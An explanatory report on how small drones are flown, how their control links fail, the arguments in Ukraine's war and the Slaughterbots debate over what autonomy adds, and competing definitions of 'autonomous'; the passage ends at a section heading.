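# Autonomy and remote piloting in small drones: what autonomy adds and what "autonomous" should mean

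## How a small drone is flown and which tasks software can take over

A small drone is an uncrewed aircraft light enough for one or two people to carry and launch. The class ranges from palm-sized quadcopters, which have four propellers, to small fixed-wing aircraft built much like model aeroplanes. In remote piloting, a person steers the aircraft from a distance throughout the flight, watching it directly or through its video feed. Onboard software can steer instead, and many flights combine the two. For example, a pilot may switch to a satellite-guided autopilot for a few minutes and then take back the controls. Scientific American's *What Is a Drone, Anyway?* uses this case to show how imprecise the vocabulary is.

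People disagree less about what "automation" means than about what "autonomous" should mean for a small drone. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. The function doesn't have to be difficult, so a circuit that holds a propeller at the right speed and a program that picks a route both qualify.

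### From the camera to the motors

The clearest example of remote piloting is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by hand using live video from its nose camera. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the equipment as a fairly simple quadcopter, a control station and a pair of goggles, with an average range of 5 to 15 km.

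In each cycle of the control loop, the drone's camera captures a frame, a transmitter sends it to the ground, and the pilot's goggles display it. The pilot sees a chimney ahead and moves two small sticks. The sticks give four commands: the total thrust, and the speed at which the aircraft should roll (tip sideways), pitch (tip forwards or backwards) and yaw (turn left or right). A radio sends these to the flight controller, a small computer on the drone, which converts them into a speed for each motor. The drone moves, and the cycle repeats with the next frame. A quadcopter can only move forwards by tipping so that part of its thrust pulls it along, which is one reason flying by hand takes practice.

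The human pilot is a slow part of the control loop. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced pilots flying a racing simulator. On average, the pilots' commands came 220 milliseconds after their eye movements. The pilots coped by looking ahead, first settling their eyes on a gate about 1.5 seconds, or 16 metres, before they reached it.

Looking ahead does not help against a gust. A quadcopter is unstable without constant control and very sensitive to disturbance, as *Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Networks* (2018) explains, so it needs corrections much faster than a person can supply them. The flight controller therefore runs a second, inner loop of its own. It reads the stick positions, reads the gyroscope (a sensor that measures how fast the drone is rotating), and subtracts one from the other to get an error *e*. For each axis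 it then computes a correction, usually by the formula

correction = K₁·*e* + K₂·(sum of *e* over time) + K₃·(rate of change of *e*)

The K₁ term responds to the present error. The K₂ term builds up to counter a steady disturbance, such as an off-centre battery, and the K₃ term damps the response so that the drone does not overshoot. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. The flight controller then divides the corrections among the motors. To roll right, it speeds up the left motors and slows the right ones.

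This inner loop usually runs 200 to 500 times a second, according to Santoro's university lectures, *Control Systems for Multi-rotors*. The developers Grob and Bresciani give a default of 800 for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. A flight controller running the loop 400 times a second corrects the motors 88 times in the 220 milliseconds a racing pilot takes to respond once.

The controller that holds the rotation rate is only the innermost of several layers. In Santoro's example, a sudden disturbance tips a drone by ten degrees. Once the drone stops rotating, the rate controller has nothing left to correct, but the drone is still tilted and will slide away. Another controller has to compare the actual tilt with the desired one and command the rate controller to rotate the drone back. In PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, a position controller outputs a desired velocity, a velocity controller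 turns that into an acceleration and hence a tilt, an attitude controller turns the tilt into a rotation rate, and the rate controller drives the motors. Flight modes differ largely in how many of these layers are switched on.

Software does some of the work even when a pilot flies manually. *Acro Mode*, a documentation page for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes its hardest flight mode. The sticks set how fast the drone rotates, up to 360 degrees a second by default, and when the pilot lets go, the software holds the drone's current tilt. The throttle is fully manual. The default settings add automatic levelling and a 30-degree limit on the lean, which a pilot has to turn off to do flips.

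Betaflight, the firmware popular with FPV hobbyists, uses a rate loop to stop unwanted rotation but leaves the pilot to keep the drone level, hold its height and keep it in place. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes the firmware as leaving the human pilot "largely responsible for maintaining stability", which is consistent with this division if "stability" includes those three tasks. Betaflight's 2025.12 release introduced altitude hold and position hold, so software can now do some of this work too.

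Remote piloting and autonomous flight both rely on stabilising software, and the clearest evidence comes from a racing drone with no pilot. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to race against human champions. The network set total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands the human pilots gave, and a Betaflight controller turned them into motor commands. The network replaced the pilot but not the stabilising layer. Remote piloting of a quadcopter is therefore already partly automated, and any argument about what autonomy adds has to be about the layers above stabilisation.

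Small fixed-wing drones are controlled differently because raising the nose gains height but loses speed. PX4 therefore tracks the aircraft's total energy, ½*mv*² + *mgh*. It uses the throttle to change the total and the pitch angle to divide it between speed and height. A person flying through the autopilot can then set just a height and an airspeed.

### The link and how it fails

A remote pilot controls the drone over a link, the radio or fibre-optic connection that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. The link's delay adds to the pilot's reaction time. *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications* (2017) counts video delay from when the drone captures a frame to when the pilot's display shows it, and notes that racers were then using analogue video to keep it short. Digital video takes time to compress and decompress. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured a video delay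 of 48 milliseconds with an FPV camera and goggles. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured about 175 milliseconds for a small Wi-Fi drone hovering only ten metres away, and attributed most of that to compression and limited bandwidth. Commands to the same drone took 26 milliseconds on the wireless hop.

A mobile phone network can also carry the link. Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrone5G*, flew a camera drone over a commercial 5G network in Turkey and a private one in Norway. On the commercial network, video took 77.5 milliseconds on average, and the round trip for a command and its acknowledgement took 98. The private network's averages were 43.1 and 67.5, but the two sites differed in too many ways to compare the types of network fairly. If a command takes half the round trip to reach the drone, adding the video delay and the racing pilots' 220 milliseconds gives about a third of a second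 between an event and the drone's response on the commercial network. In that time, an inspection drone moving at 5 metres a second covers less than two metres, and a racing drone at 100 km/h covers nearly ten.

Losing the radio link is worse than delay, because the pilot can no longer control the drone. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) draws on six months in an FPV attack team. The team's drones often flew up to 10 km from the operator, and a hill or tall building in between could block the signal. The signal also weakened as a drone descended near the ground, where it had to be most precise. As many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies, and if two drones used the same channel, the result was usually a crash. Jammers cause such interference deliberately by transmitting on the frequencies used by the drone's receiver or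 the pilot's goggles. A relay on a second drone, hovering between the pilot and the aircraft, can help with terrain and distance.

A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio link. Braszko (2025) explains for the US Army in *Fiber Optic Drones* that the drone carries a spool of very thin cable, which unwinds behind it and transmits both video and commands. Radio jamming cannot disrupt the link, and buildings no longer block the signal. Makers claim ranges of 40 to 50 km, according to CSIS. Jajcay, who had not flown a fibre-optic drone, warns that the cable snags on obstacles, whereas Braszko reports that fast-flying drones unwind it without tangling even in forests. Both say that circling can tangle or break the cable. Fibre would therefore be awkward for flying round a building to inspect it, though it is useful on a one-way flight under heavy jamming.

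A drone can still control its flight after it loses contact. The quadcopter in *Real-Time Stochastic Optimal Control for Multi-agent Quadrotor Systems* (2015) could be set either to land immediately or to fly back to its take-off point.

### Seven tasks, four stages

Beyond motor control, flying a small drone involves tasks that a person or a program can do: keeping the drone stable, working out where it is, avoiding obstacles, planning its route, finding whatever it was sent to find, deciding what to do about it, and carrying out that decision.

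Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supply a way of sorting these. They divide the functions that a machine can take over into four classes:

- information acquisition, such as taking a photograph or reading a gyroscope;
- information analysis, such as working out a position or recognising a crack;
- decision and action selection, such as choosing a route or calling off a flight;
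- action implementation, such as turning the motors or releasing a load.

Each class can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level in each. The add-on modules that CSIS describes on some Ukrainian FPV drones show why it is useful to treat the classes separately. In one arrangement, an onboard chip interprets the video and shows the result to the pilot, who is still flying the drone. Analysis is automatic, but the pilot still chooses what to do. In this report, the "perception function" means acquisition and analysis together, and the "decision function" means selection.

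Some of the listed tasks belong to more than one class. Stabilising the drone cycles through all four hundreds of times a second, and avoiding an obstacle requires both detecting it and choosing a way round it.

Suppose a roofing firm sends an operator with a quadcopter to check a flat roof. The system in *TileNet* (Dunthorne and Hashim, 2026), designed to run on board a drone, could check the photographs by cutting each one into tiles and labelling every tile defective or sound. The operator can steer by hand, or software can plan and fly the route, as in the prototype in *Autonomous UAV for Building Monitoring, Detection and Localisation of Faults* (2021). The framework in *UAV-Based Infrastructure Inspections* (2026) likewise combines route planning, corrections to the path in flight and automatic defect detection.

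| Task | Main stage | Operator steers | Software flies the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | All four, in a fast loop | Software | Software |
| Locate the drone | Acquisition and analysis | Operator, by eye or video | Software, from onboard sensors |
| Avoid obstacles | Analysis, then selection | Operator | Software |
| Plan the route | Selection | Operator | Software, for a building that a person picked |
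| Find defects | Acquisition and analysis | Software flags, operator checks | Software flags, operator checks |
| Choose what to do about a defect | Selection | Roofer or owner | Roofer or owner |
| Act on the choice | Implementation | Repair crew | Repair crew |

Changing who flies the drone changes three of the seven rows, or only two if satellite positioning was already locating the drone for the operator. The rows that matter most to the roof's owner do not change.

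The flagged defects need checking because the software makes mistakes. Dunthorne and Hashim report 94.4% accuracy on test image tiles, all from one type of roofing membrane. A photograph of the size they used yields 36 tiles, so at that rate about two per photograph would be mislabelled. Some errors are hard to avoid from pictures alone. A sound roof still damp from rain looks much like one where water has stood for weeks because the slope has failed, but a roofer can ask when it last rained.

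Software can also make some decisions. The 2021 prototype discards faults that it classes as insignificant and then plots the shortest path back to the rest. A wrong decision about sending the drone for another look does little harm. Nobody in these projects proposes letting the drone decide whether to order a new roof.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to an automated action.

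With a human *in* the loop, the action does not happen until a person approves it. The inspection software might propose a closer pass over a dark patch, and the drone would hover until the operator pressed a button.

With a human *on* the loop, the drone acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. It would start its closer pass without being told to, and the operator could call it back if they saw a washing line in the way.

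A human is *out* of the loop when they can neither approve an action nor stop it once it has begun. When a drone flies itself home after its link has failed, its owner is out of the loop, even if they are standing underneath it.

An operator can be in, on or out of the loop for different tasks during the same flight. On the roof flight, the operator is out of the loop for individual motor corrections, because nobody approves or vetoes them. The operator is on the loop for a route that the software is flying, and in the loop for every defect that goes into the report. Being on the loop requires a working link, because the operator can't stop the drone if it loses the connection behind a chimney.

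## Three views of what autonomy is worth on a small drone

A roofing firm whose drone keeps losing contact behind chimneys has three ways to respond. It can buy a better radio and more pilot training. It can buy a drone whose software flies safely on its own until contact returns. Or it can question whether each drone needs its own operator, and look for software that would let one person cover ten roofs at once.

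People who build, fly and study small drones disagree in much the same ways about what autonomy is worth. Most of the argument is about weapons, because Russia and Ukraine fly small drones in huge numbers and jam each other's radio links. The three views overlap, and Ukrainian soldiers and officials have given reasons for all of them.

### A trained pilot and a sound link

Sceptics usually have in mind terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. The pilot flies until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. The software stores the target's outline, finds it in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot then fails. Videos of Ukrainian drones doing this appeared in early 2024, and many people expected jamming to stop mattering.

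About a year later, Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, in *Robot war is delayed*, found little sign of such drones in wide use. The army, the government and manufacturers were putting far more resources into fibre-optic drones. One drone operator told them that guidance was weak against jamming because strong jamming kept the drone from getting close enough for the pilot to mark anything. A manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years said much the same about quadcopters. He added that the software worked badly on moving targets and that the cameras were too poor to recognise a target 500 metres away.

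A fibre-optic cable protects the pilot's link to the drone for the whole flight, including the approach, so the pilot can change their mind until the last moment. Within the cable's reach, software isn't needed to cover for a lost link.

Igor Raikov, a platoon commander in a National Guard brigade, had a second reason for keeping his operators on fibre and ordinary radio. He said Russian soldiers had learned to hide and camouflage themselves so well that "only a living person" could identify them. Choussat (2026) argues more broadly that a drone working alone in battle would have to tell enemies from friends, see through decoys and anticipate defences while people try to fool it.

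Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, in its Kursk region in August 2024. According to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026), the drones helped make Ukraine's only supply route there unusable, and Ukraine then copied and adapted them, approving more than 80 designs within months. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

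These choices deserve more weight than a manufacturer's claims because the crews' lives depend on their equipment. But the crews were choosing between a fibre-optic cable and the guidance modules they could get at the time, many of which were unfinished. Their choices are good evidence that fibre works better than radio under jamming, but weaker evidence about what mature software could do.

The other half of this view concerns training. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators*, writes that experienced Ukrainian operators routinely fly FPV missions of 15 to 25 km, while a novice may struggle to fly the same type of drone more than a few kilometres. She also applies this point to drones with AI. When she heard about the success of the American-made Hornet, which carries AI software, she noticed that the Azov Corps was flying it. If the best units get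 the newest drones, their crews may deserve some of the credit given to the software.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the most detailed technical case for keeping pilots. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, can handle many kinds of task, whereas most guidance modules use a small network trained for one job. GovAI finds that neither type yet matches a human drone operator. The small networks respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex tasks and decisions in battle. The general-purpose models can take context into account, but they have not proved reliable at this when conditions vary, and they are too slow for many in-flight tasks.

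A more capable model also needs more computing power, which means a heavier, more expensive chip that drains the battery faster, and a small drone has little weight or power to spare. The model could instead run on a remote computer and send instructions to the drone, but jamming the link would then cut off the software as well as the pilot. GovAI expects militaries to field sophisticated autonomy first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones use simpler autonomy.

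GovAI forecasts that models as capable as today's best will not fit on board most drones for at least one to three years. The forecast assumes that current hardware limits remain and that models keep getting more efficient at the current rate. It covers only what a drone could carry; using such a model well in combat would also require faster responses and better performance on drone tasks.

Drone makers would also need access to the models. The leading American companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so outsiders cannot retrain those models on military data. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

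GovAI therefore advises the US military to train and keep many drone pilots "for the foreseeable future". It also advises preparing for rapid gains by collecting training data and building tests of whether a system meets human standards of decision-making under harsh conditions. GovAI's argument for pilots covers the next few years, and its findings don't imply that people will always fly small drones better.

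### Software where people and links are weak

Armies at war often lack both the good pilots and the good links that the first view assumes. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, starts from this shortage. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Operators get tired and frightened, their skill varies, and they can't watch all the video that reconnaissance drones produce. Bondar proposes automating the functions where these weaknesses do the most harm, chiefly recognising targets and flying the final approach. She reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets several times as often as those without it, and that soldiers can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day.

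The training claim needs a qualification. Oleksandr Soloshchenko, chief engineer at the FPV manufacturer General Chereshnya, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that guidance requires extra skills, which not all pilots have. Both claims can be true. Learning to mark a target and hand over control may take an afternoon, but someone still has to fly the quadcopter several kilometres to where the target is visible. Pilots would still need most of their flight training if software handled only the last stretch, and much less if it also flew the route.

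Bondar and Raikov disagree more directly about camouflage. Bondar writes that AI helps against decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, whereas Raikov trusts only a person to find a hidden enemy. They may have different cases in mind. Ukraine's defence ministry tests its recognition models on tanks hidden in bushes or under anti-drone nets, and software trained on thousands of such pictures could well spot a tank that a tired soldier misses. The same software would be less likely to recognise a disguise that the enemy invented after those pictures were taken. Bondar accepts that the models need constant updates from the battlefield as the enemy's methods change.

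Companies that sell guidance make the case more forcefully. Developers at VGI-9, which makes guidance software for Ukrainian FPV drones, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that optical guidance is "a tool of today" and blamed its poor reputation on rivals. They said that more than 40 Ukrainian teams were building such systems and that many had rushed unfinished products to the army, so soldiers who saw them fail concluded that the technology did not work. This explanation is plausible, but VGI-9 has a commercial interest in promoting optical guidance and in faulting its competitors.

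Two people who criticized guidance in other respects independently support the developers. The operator who thought guidance was weak against jamming used it anyway, because hills and the curve of the Earth also cut the signal as a drone descends. He said that even if the drone misses the exact spot, its chances are much better with guidance than without. The manufacturer who was unimpressed by guidance on quadcopters said it worked normally on long-range attack aircraft, which lose their video as they near the ground.

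Modules are also cheap, at a few per cent of the drone's price according to Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko. The cost of each hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. A module that adds 5% to the price therefore pays for itself once it raises hits by 5%, for example from 20 in every hundred flights to 21. This calculation leaves out the extra training and the work of fitting modules to hundreds of manufacturers' different components. Even so, a module can be well worth buying even if it is much less capable than a pilot.

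Range is the developers' other argument against relying on cables. Oleksiy Babenko, director of the large FPV manufacturer Vyriy, said that fibre covers 10 to 20 km and that guidance is for longer flights. Fibre's range has since grown, and Sutea describes a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone that reaches about 40 km. Babenko's point still holds for longer flights, or for a drone that has to circle and return without tangling its cable. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) extends the point to the US military, which he thinks should assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations.

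People who hold this view would not let software choose whom to attack. Bondar reports that in Ukraine people still decide whether to engage a target, and that the long-term plan is to automate everything else. Quantum Systems, a German manufacturer with more than 500 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, told CSIS that it invests heavily in AI but wants ethical judgements and final decisions to stay under direct human control. Steckler (2026), a research scholar at GovAI, gives practical reasons for the same limit. He warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to software could endanger soldiers, make conflict more likely and discourage militaries from using the systems at all.

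Terminal guidance makes that line harder to maintain. Bondar describes current practice as human-in-the-loop because operators can override the software. Strictly, that puts them on the loop, and only while the link works. The main reason to buy terminal guidance is that the link may fail. When it does, the operator has already chosen the target by marking it and cannot call off the strike if a civilian car pulls up alongside. If the software strikes 20 seconds later, unsupervised, it is still carrying out a human decision, but the facts behind that decision may have changed.

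### Drones without a pilot each

The third view is that the main limit is the number of pilots. Guidance may help a pilot hit more targets, but each drone still needs its own pilot, so a force or company can fly only as many drones at once as it has pilots. If one person could look after ten drones, the same staff could fly ten times as many, even if the software flew each one slightly worse.

Ukraine has the most urgent reason to want this. Russia's forces greatly outnumber its own, and the officials Bondar interviewed repeatedly said their goal was to take soldiers out of direct combat and put machines in their place. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold the front line. The officials' goal covers two things, and only one requires autonomy.

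In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely. The attack shows that remote control can move soldiers out of danger, which is a great gain, but every manually controlled machine still needs someone to operate it. Using fewer people is harder. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group is trying to do this by putting one operator in charge of a whole raid. Arms companies have noticed the demand for this. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) calls manpower a bottleneck while promoting the company's own AI drone controller.

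Delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing have a commercial version of the same problem. Suppose a round trip takes 15 minutes and a pilot costs $30 an hour. With one pilot per drone, labour costs $7.50 per parcel, which is a lot to add to the price of a lunch. If one person can supervise 20 drones, that falls to about 38 cents. The pilot may well fly better than the software, but the customer has no reason to pay more for that. The Computing Research Association's *Computing on the Fly* (2026) lists both scaling to millions of drones and scaling human oversight to match among the field's core challenges.

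Goncharuk (2025) goes further in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* and wants the United States and its allies to build systems that perceive, decide and act without satellite positioning or data links. Otherwise, he argues, their equipment will fail as soon as an enemy cuts the connection.

Russia has probably fielded such a drone already. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found no communication parts through which an operator could control them, but did find enough onboard computing power to run perception and decision software. The drones appear to select their own targets. CSIS adds that Russia continues to develop the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. An army willing to accept such casualties can evidently field a drone with no pilot, but the casualties are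 reason to doubt that the drone attacks the right targets.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Autonomy could let a few people attack with thousands of drones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, dramatised that danger in *Slaughterbots*, a short film he released in November 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against politicians and student activists.

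The argument predates the film. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) says autonomous weapons matter strategically more because they scale than because of any superiority over human soldiers. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* concludes that the harm from autonomous weapons depends on how many weapons someone has, and no longer on how many people are available to operate them.

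Russell agreed with much of the first view. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that human pilots would be more effective for the time being and that anyone launching a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots. He thought autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones. He compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work.

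He also thought that such a weapon would not have to be very reliable. A self-driving car must almost never fail, but an attacker could be satisfied with drones that worked half the time. GovAI's finding that AI falls short of human operators is therefore less reassuring than it appears. The shortfall matters much less to someone who wants to kill a crowd than to an army that wants to spare civilians and its own troops.

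Paul Scharre answered a few weeks later. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and he works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. His objection was to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

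- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre was most confident about defences. He argued that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film, and that layered defences would deal with larger drones that blast a way in for the rest. He later gave Breaking Defense (2019) a longer list: jamming, high-powered microwaves, interceptor drones, nets and bullets. Russell told Crowder that he knew of nothing that worked against a large swarm. A defensive swarm might work, but defenders would need one almost everywhere an attacker might strike.

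They also disagreed about a treaty. Scharre thought a ban would not stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology had already spread too far. Russell's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. He pointed out that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty prevents mass production, and the important thing is to keep large quantities off the market. In January 2018, Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark published a detailed reply to Scharre. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they argued that history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would fail.

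By the end, the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, pointed to a recent attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He expected more and larger attacks of this kind, using drones that were more autonomous and could eventually cooperate. He doubted only that non-state groups would get enough of them to be comparable to weapons of mass destruction. By Scharre's account, both sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would respond.

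The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for each side. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, so a government under pressure can mass-produce small armed drones, though these were for fighting an invading army. Jamming, one of the defences on Scharre's list, doesn't work against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone that flies without a pilot has no pilot for jamming to cut off. Physical barriers and shotguns are in use, as Scharre would have expected, but Sutea finds that no single countermeasure is enough. The war has not tested Russell's central claim, because people still pilot most of the drones.

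### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence bears on all of them.

If software doesn't fly as well as a trained pilot, money spent on training keeps its value wherever the control link holds. How well software compares may depend on the pilot. Races pit it against champions, but a new recruit is the fairer comparison for an army short of pilots and time.

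The value of autonomy on a small drone depends on when the control link fails as well as how often. A cable prevents most link failures within its range. Terminal guidance helps only if the link fails after the pilot has marked a target.

The third view holds only if one person can run several drones at once in ordinary service, including on days when several of them have problems at the same time. Software that often needs a person's help saves little labour, however well it flies the rest of the time.

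*Can people hand over decisions as safely as perception?* Bondar and the guidance developers let software recognise targets but leave the decision to attack to a person. If software could make that decision equally well, the person would only slow things down. If it can't, thousands of drones flying without pilots would repeat the same bad decision. Better recognition would help a drone tell a tractor from a tank, but not decide whether to attack a real tank parked beside a school.

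## What "autonomous" is taken to mean, and which meaning suits a small drone

Officials, engineers and soldiers attach at least five meanings to "autonomous", and an ordinary small drone can count as autonomous under one but not another. Suppose a pilot marks a parked truck, a hill cuts the link, and terminal guidance flies the armed drone the last 300 metres. European aviation rules would treat the drone as operating autonomously once the link fails, because the pilot can no longer intervene. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon throughout under the Pentagon's definitions, because a person chose the truck.

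International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2026) write that negotiators in Geneva, who took up the task a decade ago, only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons and still have not defined them. Horowitz and Kahn also trace part of this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to a mismatch of terms. Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon of "autonomous weapon systems", which do not cover the same machines.

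Much of the disagreement arises because people wrote these definitions for different purposes, such as deciding which drones may fly without a permit or which weapons need a senior official's approval.

### No pilot can intervene

The manual on remotely piloted aircraft from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says an autonomous aircraft "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". In an autonomous operation, it says, the aircraft is "operating without pilot intervention". Shively (2017) quotes both descriptions in *Autonomy and Automation*, a paper for an ICAO panel. The European Union (2025) uses slightly different wording in the current text of its Regulation 2019/947 on drone flights, where the aircraft operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

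Small differences between definitions can change whether a flight counts as autonomous. A surveyor launches a mapping drone on a preset route and keeps a thumb near the button that would take back control, but never presses it. The flight fits ICAO's description of an autonomous operation because it went ahead without pilot intervention, but it does not fit the EU's because the surveyor could have intervened at any moment.

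Regulators have good reason to like the EU's definition, because an inspector can check whether a drone has a working receiver and a command that overrides the software. But the answer depends on the radio, not on what the software can do. ICAO's manual excluded autonomous aircraft and their operations from its scope. As Shively pointed out, a drone that has lost its link is operating without pilot intervention, so the wording also excluded lost-link flights, which the manual discusses in six chapters. A hobby quadcopter that loses contact behind a chimney and flies home would become autonomous when the radio failed and stop being autonomous when it reconnected, even though the same software ran throughout.

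Shively proposed adding a question about predictability. If a system on board follows preset rules and always gives the same output for the same inputs, he calls it automated, whether or not the pilot can intervene. If its behaviour can't be reliably predicted, he calls it "human/autonomy teaming" when the pilot can intervene and autonomous when the pilot can't. By this definition, the quadcopter flying home by preset rules is automated.

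This repairs the lost-link problem but creates a new one, because behaviour can be repeatable without being predictable. A trained neural network whose weights no longer change will usually give the same answer each time it receives the same picture, but its designers can't say in advance what answer it will give for a picture unlike any it was trained on. Such a network is automated by the first half of Shively's test but not by the second. Much of the software that drones now use to recognise objects is of this kind.

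### Doing a task from its own sensing

Roboticists define autonomy in relation to a task. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". According to a note in the standard, autonomy comes in degrees, which depend on the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people.

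Even a simple machine can meet this standard. Horowitz and Kahn mention a light-chasing "electric dog" that the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built in 1916. If chasing a light was its intended task, the dog was autonomous at that task.

Under ISO's wording, whether a drone is autonomous also depends on the task. A hand-flown quadcopter is autonomous at holding a steady tilt, because its flight controller does that by itself from gyroscope readings. It is not autonomous at getting to the far side of a field, because a person steers it. In that task it resembles the remotely operated arm that ISO lists among devices that are not robots.

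ISO's draft revision, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition and also describes modes of operation. In the semi-autonomous mode, a person and a program steer at the same time and either can override the other. Many camera drones work like this near obstacles. If the pilot pushes the stick towards a wall, the software keeps the drone from flying into it. A definition based only on human intervention doesn't cover cases like this, where the software overrides the person.

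### Coping with surprises

EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a guidance page from the EU's aviation safety agency, defines "autonomous" much more strictly. An autonomous drone flies safely without a pilot and uses artificial intelligence to cope with "all kinds of unforeseen and unpredictable emergency situations". An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set before take-off, and its pilot has to take over when something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle.

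The guidance and the regulation it explains therefore each classify some drones as autonomous that the other does not. A drone with no receiver that follows a preset route, and would fly into a newly erected crane, meets the regulation's definition because no pilot can intervene, but it falls far short of the guidance's. A drone that could handle any emergency, but whose pilot is watching and ready to stop it, is autonomous under the guidance but not under the regulation.

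EASA allows automatic drones in every category of flight but bars autonomous ones from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. It says autonomous drones need more thorough checks than that category provides.

Those checks would be hard to design for the definition in the guidance. A tester can subject a drone to gusts, a dead motor and a flock of gulls, but the tester foresaw each of these. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's wording, which Shively quotes, is a little easier to apply. Under it, an autonomous system can respond to situations "not pre-programmed or anticipated in the design", so a tester could at least compare an event with the design documents. The answer would still depend on how the documents describe the situations the designers anticipated. If a drone dodges a washing line, for example, its designers probably anticipated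 obstacles but may never have considered washing lines.

### Working out how to reach a goal

Other definitions concern whether a system makes its own choices. ASTM, an American standards body quoted in *Autonomous Operations Basics*, describes autonomous systems as "self-directed toward a goal", whereas an automated system carries out a predefined process that a person may monitor and override. NASA similarly uses "autonomy" to mean achieving goals independently of external control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande (2026), applies the idea to armed drones. In its account, a person gives the drone a goal, and the drone plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike.

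This definition matches everyday speech better than the others, but almost any instruction can count as a goal. "Stay level" leaves the software to choose motor speeds. "Fly to this point" leaves it to choose the tilt as well, and "photograph the whole roof" leaves it to choose the route. A drone told to "keep this building dry" would have to decide whether the roof needed photographing. Each instruction leaves more to the software than the last, and ASTM's wording doesn't set the point where automation becomes autonomy.

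Even careful writers can use "autonomous" in more than one sense. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone, but later say that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true, because Russia's V2U appears to choose its own targets, which is enough for the Pentagon's definition, but may not do everything on Bondar and Mande's longer list.

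### Selecting and engaging targets

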